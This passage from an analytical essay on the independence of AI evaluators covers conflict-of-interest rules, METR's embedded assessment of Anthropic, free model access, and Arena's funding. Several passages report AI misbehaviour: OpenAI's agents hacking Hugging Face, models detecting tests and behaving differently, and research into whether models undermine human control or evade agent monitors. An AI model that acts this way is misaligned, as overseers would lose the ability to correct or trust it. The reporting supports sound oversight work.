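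Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes several of its clauses in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, including one from Section 2.2, on control: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the company whose model the evaluator tests. If that company owned the evaluator or ran its board, the evaluator would clearly fail. The clause is harder to apply if the company is only the evaluator's largest customer, because the wording does not specify what share of income amounts to control.

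Evaluators seem to read AEF-1 as allowing payment. Transluce accepts paid evaluations under a policy it designed to be consistent with the standard. The Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators sets a clearer limit by ruling out payment that depends on the findings.

Section 2.3 requires an evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy for its independent evaluations and put it into practice. Transluce's policy cites this requirement. METR has also published a policy, but its rules on donations are very different. Section 2.3 therefore lets readers hold an evaluator to its published policy without requiring all evaluators to adopt the same rules.

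Section 2.4 requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Item 3 requires disclosure of any equity stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator. Item 5 covers whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the tested company or a direct competitor. Most of the argument about AEF-1 comes from the difference between the broad requirement in section 2.4 and the narrower questions that follow from it.

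### Bak-Coleman's objections

After his first post, people involved in the Forum's work referred Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He responded on 3 December 2026 with a post about its loopholes, which begins with an invented case. A brother and sister found an AI company, and their father is asked to invest. The brother gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluator, which the father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He also fears that a harsh report would cost him future work there. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

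The word "specific" matters. A pending job offer from the company is a potential conflict of interest, so the brother would break section 2.4 by hiding it. But he could truthfully answer the question about simultaneous employment without mentioning the offer, and a reader who relied on that answer would not suspect a conflict.

#### Past jobs and job offers

Item 5 supports this objection. It covers only simultaneous work, so an evaluator can answer "No" even if they left the company last month, finished a consulting project last week or received a job offer this morning.

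Scientific journals also ask authors about earlier ties. *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submits a paper. The disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which many medical journals use, covers the past 36 months, with no time limit on support for the work itself. A researcher who left OpenAI 40 months before submitting a paper about it would have to disclose the job under the *PNAS* rule but could leave it off the committee's form. Under item 5 of AEF-1, the researcher could answer "No" the day after leaving.

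Bak-Coleman gives two examples of evaluators who had previously worked for OpenAI. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited for evaluations and infrastructure in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor in its safety documentation for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model's behaviour in conversations about mental health. Readers would probably want to know about both men's past work, though neither example shows that it changed a finding.

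A look-back period only requires disclosure, while a cooling-off period keeps people out of certain work for a while after they change jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between AI companies and auditors, and mandatory disclosure of financial ties. It came out a month after AEF-1, and at least four people who worked on AEF-1 are among its authors, judging by the author list in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that its authors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

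A cooling-off period limits an evaluator's staffing more when it covers more companies. If a researcher who leaves OpenAI cannot assess OpenAI for a year, the evaluator can assign that person to Google's models. If the rule also covers OpenAI's direct competitors, the researcher cannot assess any frontier company, and a small evaluator loses a specialist for a year.

The opposite move, from evaluator to company, is harder to regulate because former staff no longer answer to the evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests contractual cooling-off periods to protect the secrets that evaluators learn inside a company. A similar clause could stop a company from hiring the people who evaluated it until some months after the report.

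#### Control by a competitor

Section 2.2 rules out control by the company whose model is being tested but does not mention its rivals. As Bak-Coleman argues, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaking this clause. The danger would usually be an unfairly harsh report, though two companies that each controlled the other's evaluator might instead give each other lenient reports.

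His real example is less extreme. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of the evaluators working inside the company. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, item 3 would require Goodfire to disclose it in an evaluation under AEF-1. The announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Bak-Coleman compares this with the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. Under those rules, a tie to a company is relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one discussed in a medical guideline. An expert with such a tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI evaluator could similarly let a staff member with a relevant tie explain how a system works but not write the conclusions.

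The later open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum partly closes this gap, because its condition on ownership and governance covers all frontier AI companies, not only the one under evaluation. But the letter is a call to companies and does not amend AEF-1. It is also unclear whether a minority stake like Anthropic's would count as ownership.

#### Family and friends

This objection starts with direct equity held by a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependant, the same relationships that Transluce's policy covers. In the invented case, a sister owns the shares. Friends and colleagues would be even further removed from those relationships, although the general sentence in section 2.4 is broad enough to include them.

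A tie through marriage doesn't have to involve shares either. Paul Christiano, whose spouse helped lead the Hugging Face investigation, later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, which Transluce's policy treats as part of OpenAI. But Transluce's minimum rule excludes people only for their own jobs or for significant financial interests, including a spouse's. It would not require an investigator to step aside because their spouse held an unpaid seat on the foundation's board. Under METR's more general test, whether the investigator should step aside would at least be in question.

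A checklist cannot cover every relationship, and few people would want an evaluator to publish a list of its researchers' friends. The evaluator could privately ask each staff member whether anyone close to them works for the company. The report could then describe the tie and the staff member's role in the assessment without giving names.

#### Future access

An evaluator may soften a report so that the company will invite it back. The test in Section 2.2 is whether the company exercised control, and a company does not clearly exercise control just because it might refuse a future request. Bak-Coleman is right that the clause does not deal with this.

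Rewording AEF-1 would not fully solve the problem, because every evaluator that needs unreleased models would make nearly the same disclosure, that the company can end its access. Readers would learn more from the terms, such as how long access is guaranteed and whether the company needs a reason to end it. Even full disclosure of those terms would not remove the incentive.

#### Donors' stakes

Bak-Coleman's last objection is that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Some people who fund this field do own shares in such companies. Item 3 does not address this objection, because it covers stakes in the evaluator. US charities such as METR and Transluce have no shareholders, so any influence rich donors have over them comes through gifts.

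Whether section 2.4 covers them depends on what counts as a "potential" conflict. Most readers would not care if a donor who provides 1% of an evaluator's income owns a few Anthropic shares, but they probably would if the donor provides 40% and has a fortune in those shares. A precise question could be limited to direct holdings of donors who provide more than a set share of income, such as 5%, so that the evaluator would not have to investigate every small gift.

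The Forum can fairly answer that AEF-1 sets minimum conditions and that its general duty to disclose covers much of what the questions omit. That duty may be enough for careful evaluators, who may disclose more than the questions require. It is less useful to readers trying to spot careless or dishonest evaluators, because a vague duty is easier to evade than a direct question.

### Applying AEF-1 to METR's assessment of Anthropic

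METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how these clauses work in a real report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

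The "No" in the table below is the answer METR recorded on its own checklist. The other answers come from applying AEF-1's clauses to METR's published rules and the known facts of the assessment.

| AEF-1 clause | Answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic control METR? (2.2) | There is no sign of it, and METR took no payment | How much METR wants to be invited back |
| Does METR publish a conflict policy? (2.3) | Yes | Whether an outsider would judge each conflict as METR does |
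| Does a competitor own part of METR? (2.4, item 3) | No, because METR is a charity | What shares METR's donors own |
| Did anyone on the team also work for Anthropic or a competitor? (2.4, item 5) | "No" | Past jobs and possible future ones |
| Did METR disclose relevant conflicts? (2.4) | It disclosed that one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job | Whether the talks affected anyone's judgement |

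The checklist would expose an evaluator that Anthropic owned or that employed someone still on Anthropic's payroll, but it doesn't cover job talks. METR disclosed those in addition to answering "No". Without that disclosure, the answer would still have been true, but readers would have had no reason to suspect that a member of the team might soon work for Anthropic.

How much this matters depends on what the evaluator did. One full-time person would have supplied 40% of the labour (1 / 2.5), while someone who joined for a single interview would have supplied very little. A reader also needs to know when the talks began and whether a colleague without such a tie checked the work.

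The conflict is more troubling in this assessment than in an ordinary test of a public model. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The conclusions therefore depended heavily on the evaluators' judgement, and outsiders cannot check them against the same evidence.

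It is also hard to guess which finding a job applicant would have preferred. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Fast progress might have pleased investors shortly before Anthropic went public, but it might also have alarmed regulators. A reader therefore can't correct for possible bias by adjusting the estimate up or down.

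Under METR's test, a reasonable outsider could well trust the assessment less after learning of the job talks, especially with so much of the evidence hidden. METR disclosed the talks, which is better than relying on the literal answer to item 5. A stricter policy would move people to other work as soon as they began such talks. With two and a half staff, that could delay the assessment, and it might tempt people to keep quiet about job offers. A less disruptive rule would let them keep collecting data but not interpret it or write the conclusions.

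### Questions to ask an evaluator

A donor, journalist or official can ask any evaluator these questions. The evaluator may have good reasons not to name individuals, but it should be able to describe the tie and the person's role.

1. What share of last year's income came from AI companies, their current employees and their former employees, and how many people gave it?
2. Which free tokens, credits or other services did you receive from companies you test, and what would they have cost?
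3. Does anyone who provides more than 5% of your income have a large direct stake in a company you test?
4. In the past four years, has anyone who worked on this report also worked or consulted for the company or a competitor?
5. Has anyone on the team discussed a job with either since the work began?
6. Does anyone on the team have a relative, partner, housemate or close friend at the company, and which parts of the report did that person work on?
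7. Whom did you keep out of this evaluation because of a conflict, and who made that decision?
8. What did the company remove from the report, and do any of your conclusions depend on it?
9. If this company never worked with you again, which of your projects would stop?

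## Accepting free model access and computing credits

METR calls independent funding "crucial for our ability to pursue the most promising research directions". But its assessments also depend on the companies being assessed, which provide free tokens, access to unreleased models and confidential documents.

### What companies give, and what money can buy

An evaluator can buy tokens for any model sold to the public, but not for an unreleased one. METR's *Updates* lists tests that METR ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before the models' release.

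Companies can also let evaluators read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. It may reveal a plan that the answer leaves out. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR tested models inside four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) and could read the models' chains of thought, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Evaluators without this kind of access can only send requests and read the replies. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research that found this too limited for many rigorous audits.

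Evaluators also cannot buy access to confidential documents. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In two other projects, companies let outsiders attack their internal systems. A METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the software Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later, a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

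Paying for tokens does not make an evaluator fully independent, because the company selling them can still close the evaluator's account. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

### Estimating what free tokens are worth

The simplest estimate multiplies the tokens an evaluator uses by their public price. Companies usually charge different prices for new text that a model reads, stored text that it reads again and text that it writes, so

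value = N<sub>new</sub> × P<sub>new</sub> + N<sub>stored</sub> × P<sub>stored</sub> + N<sub>written</sub> × P<sub>written</sub>.

At illustrative prices, an evaluator that uses 20 billion new tokens ($5 per million), 200 billion stored tokens ($0.50 per million) and 4 billion written tokens ($25 per million) in a year gets $100,000 worth of each, or $300,000 in total.

The public price probably overstates the cost to the company, which can supply tokens for less than it charges. It may also overstate the evaluator's need, because people tend to use more of something when it is free. The most useful measure of dependence is what the evaluator would have to spend to continue the same tests without free access. In the runway formula, this is extra spending. An evaluator with a balanced budget and $6 million in reserve could pay an extra $300,000 a year for 20 years, but an extra $3 million a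 year for only two.

METR does not state what its free tokens are worth, but Gyges puts their value in the millions of dollars. In a theft of credits that METR (2026) disclosed in August, the thieves used about $200,000 worth a week, which would come to $10.4 million over a full year. This gives only a rough idea of scale, because it measures the thieves' use, and METR's own may be much lower.

METR could probably pay at least part of such a bill. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Much of that money is for other work and may be spread over several years, but it means METR could do without free tokens for public models.

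### Who controls the test, and who controls what it runs on

Adan and colleagues (November 2026) developed a framework for this kind of dependence. They distinguish two kinds of control. Design authority is control over what an evaluator tests and how, including the tasks, scoring and analysis. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

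They also divide design authority into two levels. An evaluator that sets the rules, such as what counts as harm, has framework authority. One that contributes tasks or translations under someone else's rules has only content authority. A team can therefore do a lot of skilled work on a test and still have little say over what the test measures.

The researchers applied the framework to twelve AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 concerning Africa. They sorted the projects into three patterns and found a fourth pattern in international tests.

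| Pattern | Who controls the design | Who controls the resources | African projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, or shared | Others | Four, including a study of ultrasound scans run from Barcelona | None or minimal, where rated |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or no computing used | Five, including Masakhane's Uhura | Partial, or limited to critique and analysis |
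| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, fully or partly | Three, including Sunbird AI's study of speech recognition | Partial or high |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | None | Not applicable |

Teams that controlled only the design were at most partially independent. The only two projects with the highest rating controlled both their design and their resources. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a Hewlett Foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours on high-end chips. The South African team behind SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 labelled tweets, used university computers and cloud services that it paid for.

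The researchers acknowledge that this result is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve cases are also too few for a statistical finding. Neither of the two highly rated projects had to test an unreleased commercial model. Sunbird AI trained its own models, and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing ones. Their success shows that a small budget can support independent research, but an evaluator of frontier models also needs access from the developer.

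More computing power would not have solved every problem either. The Barcelona study ran on one ordinary graphics card, yet the team in Spain designed the study and did all the analysis, while hospitals in five African countries collected the scans.

#### Why a grant gives more control than credits

Adan and colleagues treat resources as the evaluator's own if the evaluator controls them for the funded period and the provider can't withdraw them at will. They count philanthropic grants as the evaluator's own, but company credits only partly. A team with a grant can usually choose where to buy computing power, and a foundation that dislikes a result can't cut off the team's access to it. Credits usually work only with the company that issued them, which may be the company being tested.

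The published terms of credit programmes support this distinction. None of the programmes checked in December 2025 renewed automatically. Amazon's cloud credits ran in 12-month cycles. OpenAI did not disclose how long its support for researchers lasted, and decided for itself whether to accept a new application. None of the commercial programmes disclosed its rules on what researchers could publish. IrokoBench, a test in 17 African languages, relied on five short-term sources, and its team had to apply to each one separately.

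The researchers did not apply their rule quite evenly. They rated Lelapa AI, a South African company that used free Microsoft credits, as partly controlling its resources. Three tests, Uhura, IrokoBench and AfroBench, also relied at least partly on credits, but they rated these tests' resources as controlled by others. Venture funding gave Lelapa AI some protection, which may explain the difference. A more generous rating would move the three tests into the constrained independence group, but the main finding would not change because all four already have the same rating for independence.

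Grants end too, and all twelve projects ran on resources with a time limit.

#### Three international joint tests

Control is divided in the same way among governments. An international network of AI safety institutes ran joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten member institutes did. In every test, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Singapore and the UK led or co-led all three tests.

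Kenya's role grew between the second test and the third. In February 2025, its institute labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili, while Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform. In July, Kenya also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring instructions. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the design of the July test without leading it, only Kenya's has no record of running a model.

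This affected the results. In July, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of answers, depending on the scoring model. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice bad scoring in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scorers.

National wealth doesn't fully explain which countries run the models, because Canada is rich and, like Kenya, has no record of running any. Public documents can't show whether the two countries wanted to run models but couldn't, or agreed to specialise in other work.

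Adan and colleagues plan to apply the framework to evaluators in rich countries. METR would probably fit the dependent innovation pattern when it assesses unreleased models, because it designs its own assessments and interprets the results, but the companies control the models. For public models, METR would move closer to constrained independence if it used its new funding to buy its tokens.

### What METR conceded for the Frontier Risk Report

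The Frontier Risk Report shows what an evaluator in this position may have to concede. In it, METR examined whether AI agents could intentionally cause harm inside the companies that build them, and grouped its findings by the agents' means, motive and opportunity. Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised METR on the pilot, describes the report of more than 300 pages as the first independent assessment of these risks across the industry.

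METR ran the pilot in two stages. According to its announcement, it first created a private report for each participating company, and the companies could then approve the release of non-public evidence. Any company could leave without a public announcement, a silent exit option that METR has linked to its need for good relations with the companies.

A company that controls the release of its own information can distort a public report by approving reassuring evidence and withholding the rest. The evaluator can still write an honest conclusion, but readers see only a selection of the evidence behind it.

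An unannounced exit can distort the comparison between companies. Suppose six companies join a pilot, two turn out to have serious problems and both leave. The public report then covers four companies with no serious problems, and readers who do not know about the exits will think the industry is safer than it is. The evaluator could reduce this risk by publishing how many companies started, but there are so few frontier AI companies that readers might quickly guess which ones had left.

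METR had an argument for accepting these terms. No law required the companies to take part, and a company might refuse to open its records if it could not withdraw quietly. The pilot gave METR non-public evidence from four competitors at once, which no outsider could have collected from their public models. METR also disclosed the concessions, so readers can take them into account.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

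In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both companies have linked their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that it had started giving METR this access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero, 2026), but it can require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological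 risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced narrower terms on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work within an agreed scope and in a secure environment on the company's premises.

Two of the assessors have described their projects. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing or use inside the company, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts.

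| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Length | Continuing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Payment | None; METR used Anthropic's free tokens for its autumn assessment | METR refuses company money; Apollo Research generally charges the market price; Transluce may charge if it discloses this |
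| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| End of access | Anthropic can end it | Access ends with the pilot unless OpenAI extends it |

The payment row gives the assessors' general policies in OpenAI's case, and the terms of each contract may differ.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and their subjects, and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. But he concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment, and hoped it would lead to something stronger.

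A narrow scope may exclude the most serious problem. For example, an assessor who reviews a company's tests for deception may never see its security logs. A fixed period, however, gives the assessor some protection if the contract prevents the company from ending the work early. METR's broader access has no obvious end date, but Anthropic could withdraw it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work in the pilot, which could help readers a great deal. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency". If OpenAI refuses to provide a set of records, Apollo Research should be able to report that it did not see them, even if it can't describe what they contain.

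### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR had a similar right when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR used that right to report how much of the key evidence was missing.

METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the numbers remain open to challenge. Bot Mutiny reports that, on Anthropic's index of model abilities, METR estimated progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders can't tell whether METR was right to settle on about two.

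Anthropic said its reason was to protect confidential information that could help other developers speed up. This reason is commercial, but it can also be defended on safety grounds. If the missing details would help competitors build powerful models faster, publishing them could increase the risk that METR exists to study.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that the company would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. For now, the committee has to rely on METR's judgement.

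Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why that is a problem. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, before METR published this assessment. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is still too young for evaluators to "verify" or "audit" much, because companies do not make standard safety claims that somebody could check. An accountant can apply settled rules to confidential books, and an outsider who trusts the rules can partly trust the result. AI evaluators have few such rules, so the public needs to see the evidence and argue about it.

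### Whether access that a company can withdraw is a real check

Gyges argued on 16 September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, while Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's staff know they could lose access if they upset the company. A contract with an auditor could at least have included enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

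Gyges also doubted that METR was big enough. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The six people now at Anthropic would be about a sixth of METR's staff. Sending six to each of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report would take 24 people and leave about 11 for everything else. METR's recent fundraising may ease this problem, but it will not give METR the power to stay at a company that wants it to leave.

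Part of this criticism concerns how Amodei described METR, which has been more modest about its role. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, written after early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude, METR stated that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight". Anthropic's October announcement, which came after Gyges wrote, ruled out a veto over METR's conclusions but left the company able to end the arrangement.

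The main argument for accepting free model access is that outside testing misses important risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Outside evaluators usually test the final version of a model, but this behaviour arose much earlier in development, so even a perfect test of the final version could not have caught it.

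Apollo Research gives three more general reasons. A model can cause harm inside a company long before its release. The danger often depends as much on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, as on the model itself. A model may also detect a test and behave differently. Apollo Research wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face incident supports its first point.

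METR's work at Anthropic is another example. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2", a level it used as an early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from data in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

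In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Nobody could have reached the latter conclusion from the public report alone, and Anthropic let METR publish it even though it was unwelcome.

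Gyges is right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything. The case for embedding is strongest if its purpose is to inform the public and weakest if a government treats it as a replacement for regulation. An evaluator can produce valuable information while the company permits it, but the company is most likely to withdraw permission when the information would hurt it most. If a company tolerates one disagreement, that does not show how it would react to a finding that threatened a major release.

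### Testing the proposed protections

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators on 18 September, before either company had announced its terms. Its signatories call for independence from the companies, the same level of access as highly privileged employees, limits on redaction, several evaluators at each company, and protection from retaliation. They also write that embedded evaluators should add to other forms of outside oversight, not replace them.

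#### Limits on redaction

The letter would allow companies to redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. This rule might not have changed much in METR's report, because Anthropic could argue that information that would help a competitor train models faster is intellectual property, and the letter does not specify who would decide whether the interest is critical.

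A limit on redactions would be more effective if an independent person enforced it. The company and the evaluator could agree in advance on someone to read both the full and redacted versions of the report and reject unnecessary redactions. OpenAI's protocols cover how disputes are resolved, so they could include such a rule. A second evaluator with the same access could also read the full report and state publicly whether the evidence supports its conclusions.

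The letter also calls for the redaction process to be "time-limited". If this only means that the company must finish its redactions by a deadline, it prevents long delays but can leave evidence secret permanently. If redactions also expired, for instance after twelve months, outsiders could later check the evaluator's judgement. The check would come too late to influence the original decision, but expecting it would give evaluators more reason to be careful and companies less reason to hide evidence that is only embarrassing.

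#### Several evaluators

Additional evaluators help most when they can examine the same evidence. Suppose each has a 60% chance of finding a serious problem. If two work independently, there is an 84% chance that at least one finds it (1 − 0.4<sup>2</sup> = 0.84). But if there is a 30% chance that the company's access rules hide the problem from everybody, the chance of finding it falls to 59% with two evaluators and 68% with four, and adding more cannot raise it above 70%.

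The assessors at OpenAI also have different assignments. Transluce is reviewing the company's tests, while Apollo Research looks for attempts to undermine control. Separate assignments cover more subjects, but the assessors may not check each other's findings. The Forum's letter calls for evaluators to cover a range of risks and to be free to publish their disagreements with each other, but that freedom is useful only if their subjects overlap.

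If a company has several evaluators, removing one doesn't end all outside scrutiny, and the others may notice the removal. But the company can compare their reports and invite back only the most lenient. Pollution auditors in Gujarat faced the same pressure to be lenient when plants could choose among them. A company with only one willing evaluator may be more reluctant to lose it.

#### Funding that survives a bad report

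The letter calls for funding that evaluators can count on even after unflattering findings, and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits. METR already has much of the financial protection because its donors have committed about $71 million, which Anthropic can't cancel. An evaluator that depends on fees from the company it works in would need another safeguard, such as full payment in advance.

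Secure funding protects the organisation but not its access to models. If Anthropic removed METR's six employees after a damaging report, METR could still pay them, but they could no longer examine Anthropic's unreleased models.

A contract could make free tokens and credits harder to withdraw. The company could provide two years of credits upfront and give up the right to cancel them except for theft or a serious breach of security. Such credits would be much closer to a grant under the definition Adan and colleagues use, because the evaluator would control them for the whole period. The credits would also have to work for the company's new models, since credits for an outdated model lose much of their value.

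Access to unreleased models needs a different clause, because the company has to keep providing it. The contract could set a minimum period, require several months' notice and limit the reasons for ending access early. The company could still refuse to renew the contract until a law requires it to give access, but the contract could let the evaluator tell the public when access ended and which work was unfinished.

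## When donations no longer cover a free public platform

METR can budget for a limited number of assessments a year, but a free leaderboard has less control over its costs because every visitor uses more tokens. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ran on donations for almost two years. Its founders then turned it into a company, which sells evaluations to the AI companies whose models it ranks.

### Free model use in exchange for votes

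Arena's visitors use leading models for free and, in return, vote on pairs of answers from unnamed models. The site can compare two models that were never paired, because the Bradley–Terry method uses their results against other models. If model A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, the method predicts that A will usually beat C.

Arena converts the models' strengths into scores like those of chess players. On that scale, a model with a lead of *d* points should win a share of

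1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

of its contests. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of them, and a lead of 10 points only 51%. Many models have similar scores, so a few points can move a model several places.

The site had collected over 800,000 votes when LMSYS (2024) set out its policy. By June 2026 it had more than 82 million, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months*. The total number of visitors' conversations grew from about 250 million in September 2025 to over 700 million in June 2026, or by roughly 50 million a month. At an illustrative two cents' worth of tokens per conversation, those would cost $1 million a month. Arena's actual bill also depends on how many tokens the AI companies give it.

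### From gifts to a company worth $3.1 billion

LMSYS said in 2024 that Chatbot Arena ran only on gifts of money, cloud credits and credits for using companies' models, with "no strings attached". Its early supporters included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the computing company Together AI and Kaggle, Google's data-science site, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). Google's models were on the leaderboard, so Google had a stake in the ranking even though Kaggle's support was a gift.

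Latent Space's *LMArena's $100M Vision* reports that Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, set up a legal entity for the project and gave it grants before the founders had committed to starting a company. The firm later became an investor. The grants may have had no conditions, but they put the firm in a good position to invest.

The founders of LMArena, as the site was then called, announced the company in April 2025. They said they needed more resources to improve the site, and that some of them had graduated from Berkeley and wanted to keep working on it. They had not fully worked out how to make money, but expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations. In May, investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment arm put in $100 million.

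LMArena began selling its AI Evaluations service in September 2025. The service offers AI companies, other businesses and developers detailed analysis of visitors' votes, samples of the underlying data and guaranteed delivery times. LMArena also promised flexible prices for non-profits and for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Date | New investment | Valuation | Yearly rate of sales |
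|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | About $600 million | No paid service yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| June 2026 | None announced | – | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million |

The company gave the $1.7 billion valuation in a January press release, describing it as nearly triple the previous one (LMArena, 2026). *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) reported the same figure. The October figures come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The three rounds total $450 million.

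The sales figures are annualised, meaning they project recent sales over a full year. A rate of $100 million is about $8.3 million a month. IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026) described these sales as predictable subscription income, but The Next Web reported that Arena's chief executive acknowledged they were not recurring. Customers pay for what they use, so Arena could lose half of these sales if they test half as many models next year.

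Felicis, one of Arena's investors, says the customers are AI labs and businesses that rely on outside evaluation for important decisions. The sales figures don't show how much each customer pays. Only a few companies build leading models, so Arena may depend on a handful of them, as some non-profits depend on a handful of donors. High sales don't show that Arena makes a profit or will keep its customers, though Angelopoulos calls it "a durable business".

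### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

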